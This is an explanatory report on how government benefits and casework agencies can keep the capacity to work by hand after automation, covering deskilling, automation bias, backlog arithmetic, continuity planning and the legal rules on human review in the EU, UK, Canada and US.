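# Keeping government agencies able to work by hand after automation

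## What manual fallback is and why automation weakens it

Manual fallback means doing an agency's work by hand when staff cannot use or trust the automated system. The agencies in question pay benefits, decide visa applications, keep registers and collect taxes, and many now leave much of their casework (the handling of individual claims, applications or files) to software. An agency's fallback capacity is the volume and quality of work it could still deliver without that software.

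If a benefits office's eligibility software stops working on a Monday morning, caseworkers may have to decide about 400 new claims, a normal day's intake, with the regulations, a calculator and a paper form. Their ability to do this is the office's fallback capacity. They once worked out entitlement themselves, but for six years the software has done it and they have confirmed the results. If the software instead keeps running, but a weekend update has made it ignore childcare costs, it will issue awards that are all slightly too low. Noticing this fault depends on the office's verification capacity, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) defines as the ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker that staff usually have.

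An office can keep the ability to catch wrong decisions but lose the ability to process claims by hand, or the reverse. Four skilled quality reviewers may be able to spot a wrong award in a sample of files but be unable to decide four hundred claims a day. An office full of former manual caseworkers could process a day's claims by hand, yet let wrong awards through for months because nobody normally opens the files behind the results. Australia's "robodebt" program, an automated scheme introduced in 2016 to find welfare fraud, wrongly identified 450,000 people, according to Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. A plan for outages would not have helped, because the system was running when it made these errors.

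### The five parts of fallback capacity

To work by hand, an agency needs enough people, practised skills, access to records outside the automated system, written procedures and forms, and legal authority to make decisions or payments without that system. Because it needs all of these at once, the one in shortest supply limits how much work it can do.

The number of people an office needs to work by hand is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If a claim takes 45 minutes by hand, 400 claims a day take 300 hours, or 40 people working seven and a half hours each. An office that kept only 15 people because software did the rest will clear 150 claims a day, however able those people are, and its backlog will grow by 250 every working day. The savings expected from automation often come from reducing headcount. According to the Policy Options article, Canada's government is combining the deployment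 of AI "at scale" with a plan to cut 28,000 jobs by 2029.

Skill can disappear while headcount holds steady. Forty people who have only ever confirmed the software's results are, for this purpose, forty trainees.

Staff also need records, because even those who remember every rule cannot apply it to a claimant whose file is gone. A fire that broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 destroyed more than 850 terabytes of data that had no backup (Jennings-Trace, 2025, *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*). A milder outage has the same effect while it lasts if the only copy of a claimant's address, last award and bank details is in the system that is down.

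Procedures and forms get too little attention. A manual written after automation may explain which screen to open but not how to calculate the amount, and the paper form in the cupboard may predate several rule changes. A small example comes from Britain, where a cyber attack on 26 November 2026 hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* told people with a change to report to phone the department, which had put on extra staff, but it told anyone using Tell Us Once, the online service for reporting a death, to keep trying online and gave no alternative.

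Legal authority is the part of manual fallback that an operations manager is most likely to overlook. For Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, the regulations allow an official to backdate a claim by up to a month if the claimant could not claim because "the official computer system was inoperative". *AM v SSWP (UC)*, a case summary from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, concerns a claimant who did not know what income to expect and had trouble with an online question about it. The tribunal agreed that the question was likely to confuse such a person, but the rule did not permit backdating because the computer had worked properly that day. A 2023 Upper Tribunal case, published by The National Archives, depended on whether a system overloaded in the first days of lockdown counts as inoperative. The judge who gave permission to appeal thought the point arguable. In both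 disputes, an official could have understood what had gone wrong, but the power to put it right depended on whether the system counted as "inoperative".

The law can also give a government extra powers in an emergency. When hackers paralysed the German district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld in July 2021, the district, which has 157,000 people, could not pay welfare benefits. It declared a catastrophe, which Rinke (2021) described as a formal step that let it call for federal help. DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021) reported that the district expected to be offline for a week or more.

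Denmark has been gradually simplifying its legislation to suit automated case processing. Plesner observes in *The Double Darkness* that automated case handling implies less professional discretion for officials. That could leave caseworkers with no lawful room for judgement when the software is down. Simpler rules could also help, since they are easier to apply by hand.

### Bainbridge's argument

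*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a British psychologist, explains why automation erodes manual skill in particular. It discusses chemical plants, power stations and cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine. The operator keeps the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate" and gains the duties of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. In the benefits office, the software processes the claim from a single tenant on a steady wage, while the caseworker handles the household with three irregular incomes.

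But the routine work also kept operators in practice. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level with a few adjustments and it settles smoothly, while under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who has monitored the plant since it was automated may now be inexperienced. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators build working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result, and they retain little from classroom teaching without exercises.

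Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the day, which were monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An agency's fallback will likewise look strongest in the first years after automation, while the people who used to do the work are still employed there, so a successful exercise in year two is poor evidence that the fallback will work in year ten.

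Finally, when a human has to take over from an automated system, something is probably already wrong, and the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload, but automation leaves operators less skilled and with a heavier workload.

Watching a machine does not keep its operator sharp. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions step by step when it decides faster, and on more criteria, than they can, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing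 that, practice on a simulator. The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to an office. A reactor can fail in seconds, while a housing claim can wait until the afternoon, and casework does not require manual dexterity. Bainbridge conceded that people who are free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But in an office, too, knowledge fades, successors never acquire it, and hard cases arrive without the easy ones that used to teach people how to handle them. Time pressure also returns as a queue builds, so the argument is weaker for a benefits office on the first morning of an outage than for a control room, but it grows stronger with every day of backlog. Written instructions will not make up for the lost knowledge. Bainbridge pointed out that procedures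 cannot cover every possibility, and that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later commentary, goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset without which few of the usual safety measures would work.

Gan and Gan add an economic reason why good managers let manual skill decline. The better an automated checker is, the fewer additional errors extra human skill catches while the checker is working. In their model, an organisation that weighs costs against errors therefore pays for less practice when it buys a better checker, and its decision makers foresee the loss of skill and accept it. In their numerical illustration, a more informative checker raises the share of errors caught in normal running from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. When the checker first fails, however,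 staff who had the better one catch 21.5 percent of errors, against 75 percent for staff who had the worse one. These figures come from chosen parameters, not measurements of a real agency, but their direction fits clinical evidence that doctors detected less in unaided colonoscopies after AI assistance came into use.

### Lost skill, automation bias and lost context

A reviewer who approves a wrong result may lack the skill to see the error, may have the skill but defer to the machine anyway, or may not know what has been happening in the case. These three problems look the same to an outside observer.

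Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. For example, a benefits caseworker who has to process a self-employed couple's claim by hand might average the wrong months of their uneven earnings. Even a caseworker who is paying full attention can make this mistake if they have forgotten the rule, or never learned it because they were hired after the software arrived.

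Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, even when one has the skill to know better. According to Policy Options, Canada's immigration department refused an application for permanent residence because the applicant's job duties did not match the Canadian work experience claimed, but generative AI had invented those duties. The department says its tools do not reject applications on their own, so a person presumably approved the refusal, and comparing the stated duties with the applicant's own papers takes no rare expertise. Haste may also explain the mistake, and it tends to make people defer more to machines. Automation bias also occurs with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users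 who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) says that a person can go on reviewing and approving while attending "only superficially" to the details that need human judgement.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over from an automated system whose recent behaviour they have not followed. Researchers often use the term to include lost skill, but the narrower sense is more useful here because even an expert may not know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The equivalent in casework is knowing the file. Quebec's Project UNIR, an AI-driven overhaul of social assistance launched in 2025, eliminated the agents who had followed each client from beginning to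 end and divided the tasks in a file among officials in different regions. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him that he was ineligible. Tusikov and Haggart argue in Policy Options that the lack of an agent who knew his file made the mistake worse, though their opinion piece cannot show what an assigned agent would have done. Even an experienced official who opens a file for the first time does not know what colleagues have told the claimant.

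These failures need different remedies. Practice, including refresher courses, rebuilds skill, but it doesn't restore lost context or help when a skilled reviewer has stopped checking the system's output. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts too and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. Changing the order of work is more promising. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, which is a reason to have reviewers record a provisional answer first. To preserve context, an agency needs a named owner for each file, a usable case history and time for staff to read it.

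### The case against keeping human reserves

Many old office skills are not worth keeping. No tax authority has clerks practise adding long columns of figures in case the calculators fail. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls the worry about de-skilling "far from fanciful" in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, but the worry can be reasonable even if some lost skills aren't worth preserving.

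Letting the human reserve shrink can make economic sense. Practice takes time that staff could spend on claims, and in the model that Gan and Gan use, access to a better checker lowers the best achievable total of errors and upkeep even as the reserve shrinks. Bainbridge also thought that when a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the straightforward solution is to shut it down automatically rather than ask a human to save it.

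A second system may protect against an outage better than a human reserve, since no clerical workforce could run a national population register at its normal speed. After the Daejeon fire, the South Korean government is introducing paired running systems for resident registration, public finance and disaster alerts, according to 한 (2026), in *재난에도 행정서비스 '무중단'…행안부, 공공 DR 구축 시동*, for ZDNet Korea. In October 2026 the interior ministry said that it wants its most important systems back within one hour of a disaster, according to 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, for the newspaper Electronic Times. No real disaster has yet tested that target. Duplication also does not help staff check whether the software's results are correct, because a second copy of the benefits office's software would ignore the same childcare costs.

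Delaying work until systems return costs less than keeping staff able to do it by hand, and delay worked for most people during the November 2026 attack in Britain. The department took some online services down as a precaution, but regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal, according to DWP (2026). New claimants could ask for most benefits to be backdated to the day they first tried to claim, and the department promised not to sanction anyone for missing something because of the attack. For a claimant who can wait a week, that is probably better than a hurried award by someone out of practice.

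Citizens Advice warned that three disability benefits, Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance, could not be backdated. People had to claim them by telephone, and those who could not get through were advised to note when they called and how long they waited. Backdating also gives no immediate help to households that have run out of money, and they were advised to ring the department.

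## Deciding which services must continue by hand, and how many staff that takes

A benefits agency that loses its software cannot do all of its work by hand, but much of that work can wait. To plan for this, the agency first lists its functions and works out what harm would follow from losing each one for an hour, a day, a week and a month. It can then decide whether to continue each function by hand, defer it, pay people the last known amount, or stop it. For an ordinary benefits office, the list might look like this.

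| Function | After an hour | After a day | After a week | After a month | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular payments | None, unless a payment run is due | People due money that day cannot buy food | Many households miss rent | Arrears and evictions | Pay the last known amount |
| New claims | None | Little for most people | Claimants without savings run out of money | Debt, even if the award is backdated | By hand for people with no income; defer the rest |
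| Changes of circumstance | None | Little | Some payments are wrong | Large overpayments and underpayments | Log them all; act by hand on sudden losses of income |
| Appeals | None | Missed hearings | A growing queue | Long waits for money owed | Defer and extend deadlines |
| Emergency cases | Sometimes serious | Hunger or a night without shelter | Severe | Severe | By hand from the first hour |

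An agency needs very few people to keep paying the last known amount, since a finance team can resend the previous payment file if someone kept a copy outside the failed system. Few of those payments will be wrong in the first week, but errors will increase as claimants' circumstances change. A claimant whose pay has risen will be overpaid and end up in debt, though the agency can recover the money later. Last month's amount may be far too low for someone who has lost a job, so staff should handle reports of job losses by hand. Work such as routine statistics and publicity can stop while the system is down.

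### Business impact analysis

Continuity planners call this exercise a business impact analysis. The standard American procedure is in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Planners identify the work that depends on a system and decide how long the agency can go without it. They list the people, equipment, data and records needed to resume that work, then set the order in which to restore the system's parts.

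The procedure uses three measures of time. Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption to a piece of work that managers will accept. The recovery time objective is the longest a part of the system can be down before the effects become unacceptable. It is normally shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff need time to catch up on missed processing once the system is back. The recovery point objective is the point before the failure to which the agency can restore its data, which determines how much recent work it loses. In the guide's sample entry, for paying a supplier's invoice, the three values are 72 hours, 48 hours and 12 hours.

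Manual work plays a small part in this procedure. Swanson and colleagues describe it as "typically acceptable for only short-term disruptions", and their template has one line for any manual workaround, with the instruction "If none exist, so state." An analyst can therefore fill in the template correctly even if nobody could do the system's work by hand. The guide covers the recovery of information systems and leaves the continuity of the work itself to other plans. Its sample measure of impact is cost to the organisation, though it also suggests measuring harm to individuals. A benefits agency should put that harm first, because a late emergency payment may hurt the recipient while costing the agency almost nothing.

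The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets continuity rules for the US executive branch. Its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) requires each organisation to state how many staff an essential function needs and what skills, licences and clearances they must have. One of its examples is a need for four licensed civil engineers, experienced in road and bridge safety, at the alternate site within eight hours. The organisation must also state whether it could reduce the output without the mission failing, which for a benefits office might mean deciding only urgent claims. A smaller agency can use the worksheets in FEMA's *BPA/BIA User Guide* (2020).

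The directive treats a function as nonessential if it can wait until after the emergency. This works poorly for benefits. An appeal can wait through a three-day outage but perhaps not a three-month one, so each deferred function needs a date by which it must resume. FEMA also requires agencies to resume essential functions within 12 hours of activating their continuity plan and to sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations return. Thirty days is a long time to rely on a method that the other guide considers suitable only for short disruptions, as a backlog calculation shows.

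### The backlog calculation

Suppose 2,000 claims arrive each working day, a claim takes 45 minutes by hand, and the agency has 120 staff who each work seven productive hours. Together they work 840 hours a day, enough for 1,120 claims, so the backlog grows by 880 a day. An outage of ten working days leaves 8,800 claims. If the restored system can handle 10 percent more than the normal intake, it clears 200 old claims a day in addition to the new ones and needs 44 working days to finish. An outage of 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, would leave 18,480 claims and take about 92 working days to clear.

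Changing the staff or the minutes, with everything else the same, gives these results.

| Staff | Minutes per claim | Claims cleared a day | Backlog after ten days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 45 | 1,120 | 8,800 | 44 |
| 160 | 45 | 1,493 | 5,067 | 25 |
| 120 | 30 | 1,680 | 3,200 | 16 |
| 90 | 45 | 840 | 11,600 | 58 |
| 120 | 60 | 840 | 11,600 | 58 |
| 215 | 45 | 2,007 | None | None |

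Cutting the time per claim by a third raises output by half, while adding a third to the staff raises it by only a third. For changes of a few percent, the two have almost the same effect. Time per claim matters more in practice, because an agency is less likely to know it. Payroll records show how many people there are, but the 45-minute figure may date from when staff did the work every day. If they now need an hour, the agency has lost as much capacity as if 30 of the 120 had left. Timing staff as they process a few dozen claims by hand would reveal this with little effort. Shorter forms and printed tables of rates can reduce the time, but if staff simply hurry, some of the time saved will be lost to appeals.

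The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on the restored system's spare capacity too. The 8,800 claims take 88 days to clear with 5 percent spare capacity instead of 10, and 22 days with 20 percent. The calculation also leaves out the work of entering the paper decisions. At five minutes each, entering the 11,200 claims decided by hand would take all 120 staff just over a day.

The backlog takes 44 days to clear, but how long each person waits depends on the order in which the agency handles claims. If it takes the oldest claims first after the system returns, nobody waits more than about four and a half working days, because the system handles 2,200 claims a day. If it handles each day's new claims first and uses only the spare capacity for old ones, the last person in the backlog waits the full 44 days after the restart. The total work is the same either way, so the agency should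 choose the order before the outage.

### What triage saves

Stopping whole functions may free fewer people than managers expect. The Social Security Administration (2025), which runs the main US pension and disability benefits, has listed the work it would continue and the work it would stop if Congress failed to fund it. It would go on taking applications, hearing appeals, replacing missing payments and recording changes that affect payment. It would stop processing overpayments, replacing Medicare cards and correcting earnings records unrelated to a claim. It would still keep 88 percent of its employees at work (45,628 of 51,825). In its field offices, processing centres and digital services, 35,899 of 37,395 would stay. The employees sent home would include 1,897 who work for the chief information officer and 711 in law and policy, and not all of those sent home could start deciding claims.

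The plan is for a funding lapse of one to five days in which the computers still work, so another agency cannot copy it for a system failure. In a system failure, the information technology staff would be among the last people to send home. The Social Security Administration would also stop training and some quality reviews, which staff would need more than usual when working by hand for the first time in years. Such plans also go out of date quickly. The previous year's version, from the Social Security Administration (2024), expected 59,058 employees, so the agency's staff fell by 12 percent in a year, a loss of more people than it planned to send home in a shutdown. The same percentage fall would take the invented agency from 120 staff to about 106 and raise its ten-day backlog from 8,800 to about 10,100.

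Most of the benefit of triage therefore has to come from sorting cases within a function. If 500 of the 2,000 daily claims come from people with no income, 54 staff can decide all of them on the day they arrive. The other 66 staff can clear about 620 of the remaining 1,500. The backlog still grows by 880 a day, but it no longer includes anyone without an income. But if staff spend three minutes deciding whether each claim is urgent, sorting takes 100 hours a day, and the backlog after ten days is about 1,330 claims larger. Asking on the claim form whether the person has money for the week would do much of the sorting without using staff time.

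Doing the easy claims first reduces the number of unfinished claims but not the hours of work they need, though managers may be tempted by how quickly the numbers improve. Suppose half the claims take 20 minutes and half take 70, averaging 45. If staff do the short ones first, they clear about 1,430 claims a day instead of 1,120, and the ten-day backlog falls to about 5,700. But the agency still falls behind by 660 hours of work a day, and every claim left over is a hard one. If the restored system handles hard and easy claims equally fast, this approach shortens recovery by about 16 days. If the hard ones need a caseworker even when the software is running, it saves no time, and households with several irregular incomes wait longest.

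Provisional payment reduces hardship more than it reduces work. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 daily claims are renewals from people who already receive the benefit, and the law lets the agency extend their current award with a five-minute entry. After ten days, about 3,470 people are without a decision, compared with 8,800 if the agency doesn't extend awards. Staff must still review the 6,000 renewals properly, so they have more cases left to finish than they would without the extensions, and some of the people renewing will have to repay money. For most benefits this is still worthwhile, since a claimant can repay a modest overpayment in instalments.

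### What the DWP told Parliament

According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Conservative MP Andrew Snowden asked for two of the inputs to this calculation in October 2026. He wanted to know how many full-time equivalent officials at the DWP process claim forms for Universal Credit, Jobseeker's Allowance and Personal Independence Payment, and how many forms they had processed on an average working day in each of the last five years. The minister, Sir Stephen Timms, replied on 19 October that the information was "not held centrally" and that providing it would incur disproportionate cost.

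The reply suggests that nobody at the centre of the department had these staff numbers and daily volumes ready in one place, though a national plan for working by hand would need both. Other published figures do not supply them. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025) puts the department's group at nearly 89,000 full-time equivalent staff, but that includes everyone from senior managers to jobcentre staff. The Department for Work and Pensions' monthly release for July 2026, *DWP* (2026), counts people by grade, not by task. When another MP asked for the forecast of staffing needs in benefit processing centres, a minister gave no number, according to *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary answers.

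The department can count its caseworkers, but the total depends heavily on whom it includes. In September 2023 it told Parliament that 2,970 full-time equivalent staff made decisions on Personal Independence Payment claims (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2023). According to the notes published there, that number came from line managers' estimates and left out team leaders, case workers and administrative staff. Civil Service World's *DWP hiring more caseworkers to tackle PIP review delays, minister says* gives another departmental figure, 1,948 full-time case managers. An outage planner would need to know which of these people could decide a claim alone.

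Snowden's question was also broad. Departments may decline a written question that would cost more than £850 to answer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information and Written Questions* (2025). That is 34 hours of work at the staff rate of £25 an hour reported in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2025). Five years of daily averages for three benefits might have exceeded the limit even if the staff numbers alone did not. Outsiders cannot check, because the government lets each department decide whether to publish the estimate behind such a refusal, as the Leader of the House explained in July 2025 in another answer on Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2025).

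The reply is weak evidence for or against the department's readiness. Local managers may know exactly who can work without the software, and regular payments continued during the attack on the department a month later. Even a precise count of the people who process claims on a working system would not have shown how many could do it on paper, or how long they would take. An MP who wanted to find out could ask how many claims for one benefit arrived each day in a recent month, how many staff had decided such a claim without the software in the past year, and how many minutes it took them.

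## Legal duties to keep a human alternative or a backup process

Legislators in Europe and North America have written many rules about human involvement in automated decisions. An agency could follow all the rules described here and still be unable to process claims if its software failed for a month. The rules fall into four groups.

| What the law requires | Main examples | What may be enough to comply |
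|---|---|---|
| A human decision or review on request | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation; the UK's 2025 changes to it; US federal memos on AI | A few reviewers |
| A competent overseer | Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act | Trained people watching a working system |
| A backup process | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A plan for restoring the system |
| Work reserved for human staff | US merit-staffing rules; New York's LOADinG Act | Civil servants who approve what software has prepared |

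### Human review on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the article can still apply when a person signs off on the outcome.

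Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on an authorising law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them, so a claimant's right to a human reviewer may depend on what the national legislature wrote.

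Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software if they inform people and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit claims. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy*, from the law firm FSP, explains that ministers can make regulations on what counts as "meaningful" involvement.

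A right to review creates work only when people use it. Suppose that 1 percent of claimants ask for a human review at the invented agency from the previous section, which receives 2,000 claims a day. Reviewing those 20 cases at 45 minutes each takes 15 hours, which three reviewers can handle. If the software fails, those three can decide only 28 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day. Deciding them all would take 215 people, and neither Article 22 nor its British replacement requires the agency to keep that many.

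Three reviewers may also be too few while the software is running, because requests will surge if it repeats a mistake in thousands of cases. If 5,000 people contest a faulty batch of decisions, the three reviewers will need 179 working days to review them all. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger failure in Michigan, where the state used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Later analysis found that 93 percent of the system's fraud findings were wrong and that most cases had no human review before taking effect. At 45 minutes each, reviewing 40,000 cases would occupy all 120 staff of the invented agency for about 36 working days.

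The United States briefly had nonbinding guidance that would have given staff more practice. In 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and one of its five principles was "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback." Under it, people should be able to choose a human over an automated system where appropriate, and to reach a human if the system failed or made an error. Whoever ran the system should also maintain the human process and train its operators, which comes close to a duty to keep fallback capacity.

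In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, made part of the principle compulsory. Its memo M-24-10 required agencies using AI that affected people's rights to have a person promptly consider the case of anyone contesting a harmful result. Agencies also had to let people opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead. Both duties applied only where practicable.

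OMB replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which dropped the opt-out. Agencies must still train the people who operate high-impact AI, provide human oversight and offer human review and appeal where appropriate. *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, by Michael Karanicolas in The Regulatory Review, notes that the new memo also delayed the deadline for minimum safeguards until 2026.

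The opt-out would have helped with continuity by giving staff whole cases to decide. If 2 percent of the invented agency's claimants had chosen a human, staff would have decided 40 claims a day from start to finish, enough to keep four or five people in practice. An appeal gives less practice because the reviewer starts from the software's decision. Neither memo covers the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food assistance.

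### Competent overseers

The main duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

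Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work. It also does not specify how to verify that they could work competently while part of the system is unavailable. An agency could therefore comply by having ten excellent overseers, even if nobody else there could decide a claim.

Article 26 also requires an agency to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act may thus require an agency to switch off its benefits software without requiring it to have another way of deciding claims. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one technical means of making a system robust. Courts could also force an agency to stop using a system. Karanicolas warns in The Regulatory Review that a ruling against one enforcement action based on unreliable AI could taint years of enforcement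 that relied on the same method.

The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only apply rules written by people. A conventional benefits calculator may well be such a program, even though losing it for a month would do as much damage as losing an AI system.

These duties were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. In June 2026, *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, still called a delay "anticipated" and attributed it largely to slow work on technical standards, including those for human oversight. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reported that month that the new date was 2 December 2027. On that timetable, neither article of the Act binds a benefits agency in December 2026. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

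### Backup processes

Canada has dealt more directly with the possibility that a decision system becomes unavailable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, and sorts them into four levels by likely impact. The 2023 version required departments to establish recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case a system at the high end of the scale became unavailable, but required no continuity measures for systems at the low end. The law firm Osler summarised an earlier version of this duty as "contingency plans and backup systems".

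A department could probably satisfy either version with a second data centre and a contract for quick repairs. The 2023 text set no minimum number of staff, volume of cases or length of outage for which a department had to prepare. If both data centres failed or the software was faulty, a department with complete recovery documents might still have nobody ready to decide a case.

In late 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting the continuity clause on the grounds that it overlapped with the government's general security policy (*4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). The clause's advantage over a general policy was that it made the senior official in charge of the program responsible for the plan. Security specialists may know how to restore a server but not how to assess a claim on paper. The government published an updated directive in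 June 2025 (Macdonald, *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*, 2025). Departments should check that text before relying on the 2023 clause.

The directive's rule on human decisions may do more for fallback capacity. In the 2023 version, a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while software could decide alone at Levels I and II. Departments find the level by answering the 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points takes 15 percent off its risk score.

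That deduction can allow a department to remove the human from the decision. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 45 percent, which is Level II. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, so good work on privacy and data could help a department qualify to let software decide alone, even if none of its staff could resume the work by hand.

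The directive's training rules do not require employees to practise deciding cases without the automated system. The 2023 version required training in how the system works, so that employees could review and explain its operations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed recurring training at the higher levels, but this was also training in using and explaining the system.

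The same proposal would have made departments record each time a person overrode the system. Those records could help a manager judge whether staff can still check the system's work. If reviewers have overridden nothing in a year, either the system has been right every time or they have stopped checking, and the manager can find out which by having someone rework a sample of files.

The directive also covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so an old mainframe that a whole benefit depends on can fall outside it.

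### Work reserved for human staff

American "merit staffing" rules preserve more of a workforce. Since 1939, the Social Security Act has required states to staff their unemployment insurance programs on a merit basis, which means hiring for ability and protecting employees from political pressure. Ho and colleagues trace the rule to the aims of finding competent people for complicated programs and keeping services going after elections.

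States may contract out routine tasks, but the Department of Labor reserves "inherently governmental" work for merit staff. In January 2021 it said this work includes advising claimants about eligibility, analysing the facts needed to decide a claim, and making the decision. It also told states not to use automated systems to determine fraud or overpayments. But its 2012 handbook allows some automated decisions if the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Ho and colleagues say the guidance is contradictory and has left states unsure what they may automate.

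For the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance program, federal regulations generally let only merit staff interview applicants and certify them as eligible. A study for the Department of Agriculture concluded that software may organise the information, but a merit worker must make the final decision on every case. The regulation itself does not contain the words "final decision". States must report a substantial shift of work from merit staff to automated systems, but Ho and colleagues note that this rule does not limit the shift.

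These rules keep more people available than a right to review does, because someone has to handle every case. Suppose software prepares the invented agency's claims, cutting the time merit staff need for each from 45 minutes to 15. The agency can then process 2,000 claims a day with 72 people. If the software fails and they can still do the full job in 45 minutes, they will decide 672 claims a day, about a third of the intake, compared with 28 for three reviewers. But no merit-staffing rule that Ho and colleagues describe requires a state to check whether its staff can still work that fast.

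Merit staffing can also make an outage harder to handle, since it limits who can help. In 2010 the Department of Agriculture said states with heavy caseloads could use temporary workers outside the merit system for typing, data entry and scanning. With approval, these workers could also help people apply, but they could not conduct interviews or certify anyone. Later guidance allowed call-centre workers to do more. The regulations exempt disaster victims' applications from the merit rule, but a software failure may not count as a disaster.

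The pandemic showed how slowly this workforce grows. State unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its staffing rose only 42 percent from 2020 to 2021. An agency that expects to borrow people during an outage should determine in advance which of them may lawfully decide claims, and train them.

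New York took a different approach in the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which the governor signed in December 2024. The Act includes protections for state employees whose jobs AI might displace. These protections help preserve a manual fallback to the extent that they keep people who know the work on the payroll, but they don't set a minimum number of caseworkers.

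### Whether oversight duties do more harm than good

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these duties can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and compared the oversight they require with research on how people use algorithms. People often accept wrong results and sometimes override right ones, so they cannot reliably provide the protection the policies are meant to ensure. The policies still make a flawed system easier to adopt, because officials can say a human will catch its errors. When nobody does, the caseworker may take the blame instead of the agency or the vendor. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

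One argument for a legal duty is that it gives claimants grounds to sue and managers a reason to ask for money. A manager who wants to keep 20 experienced caseworkers has a stronger case if the law requires competent reviewers than if the caseworkers are kept only for an outage that may never happen.

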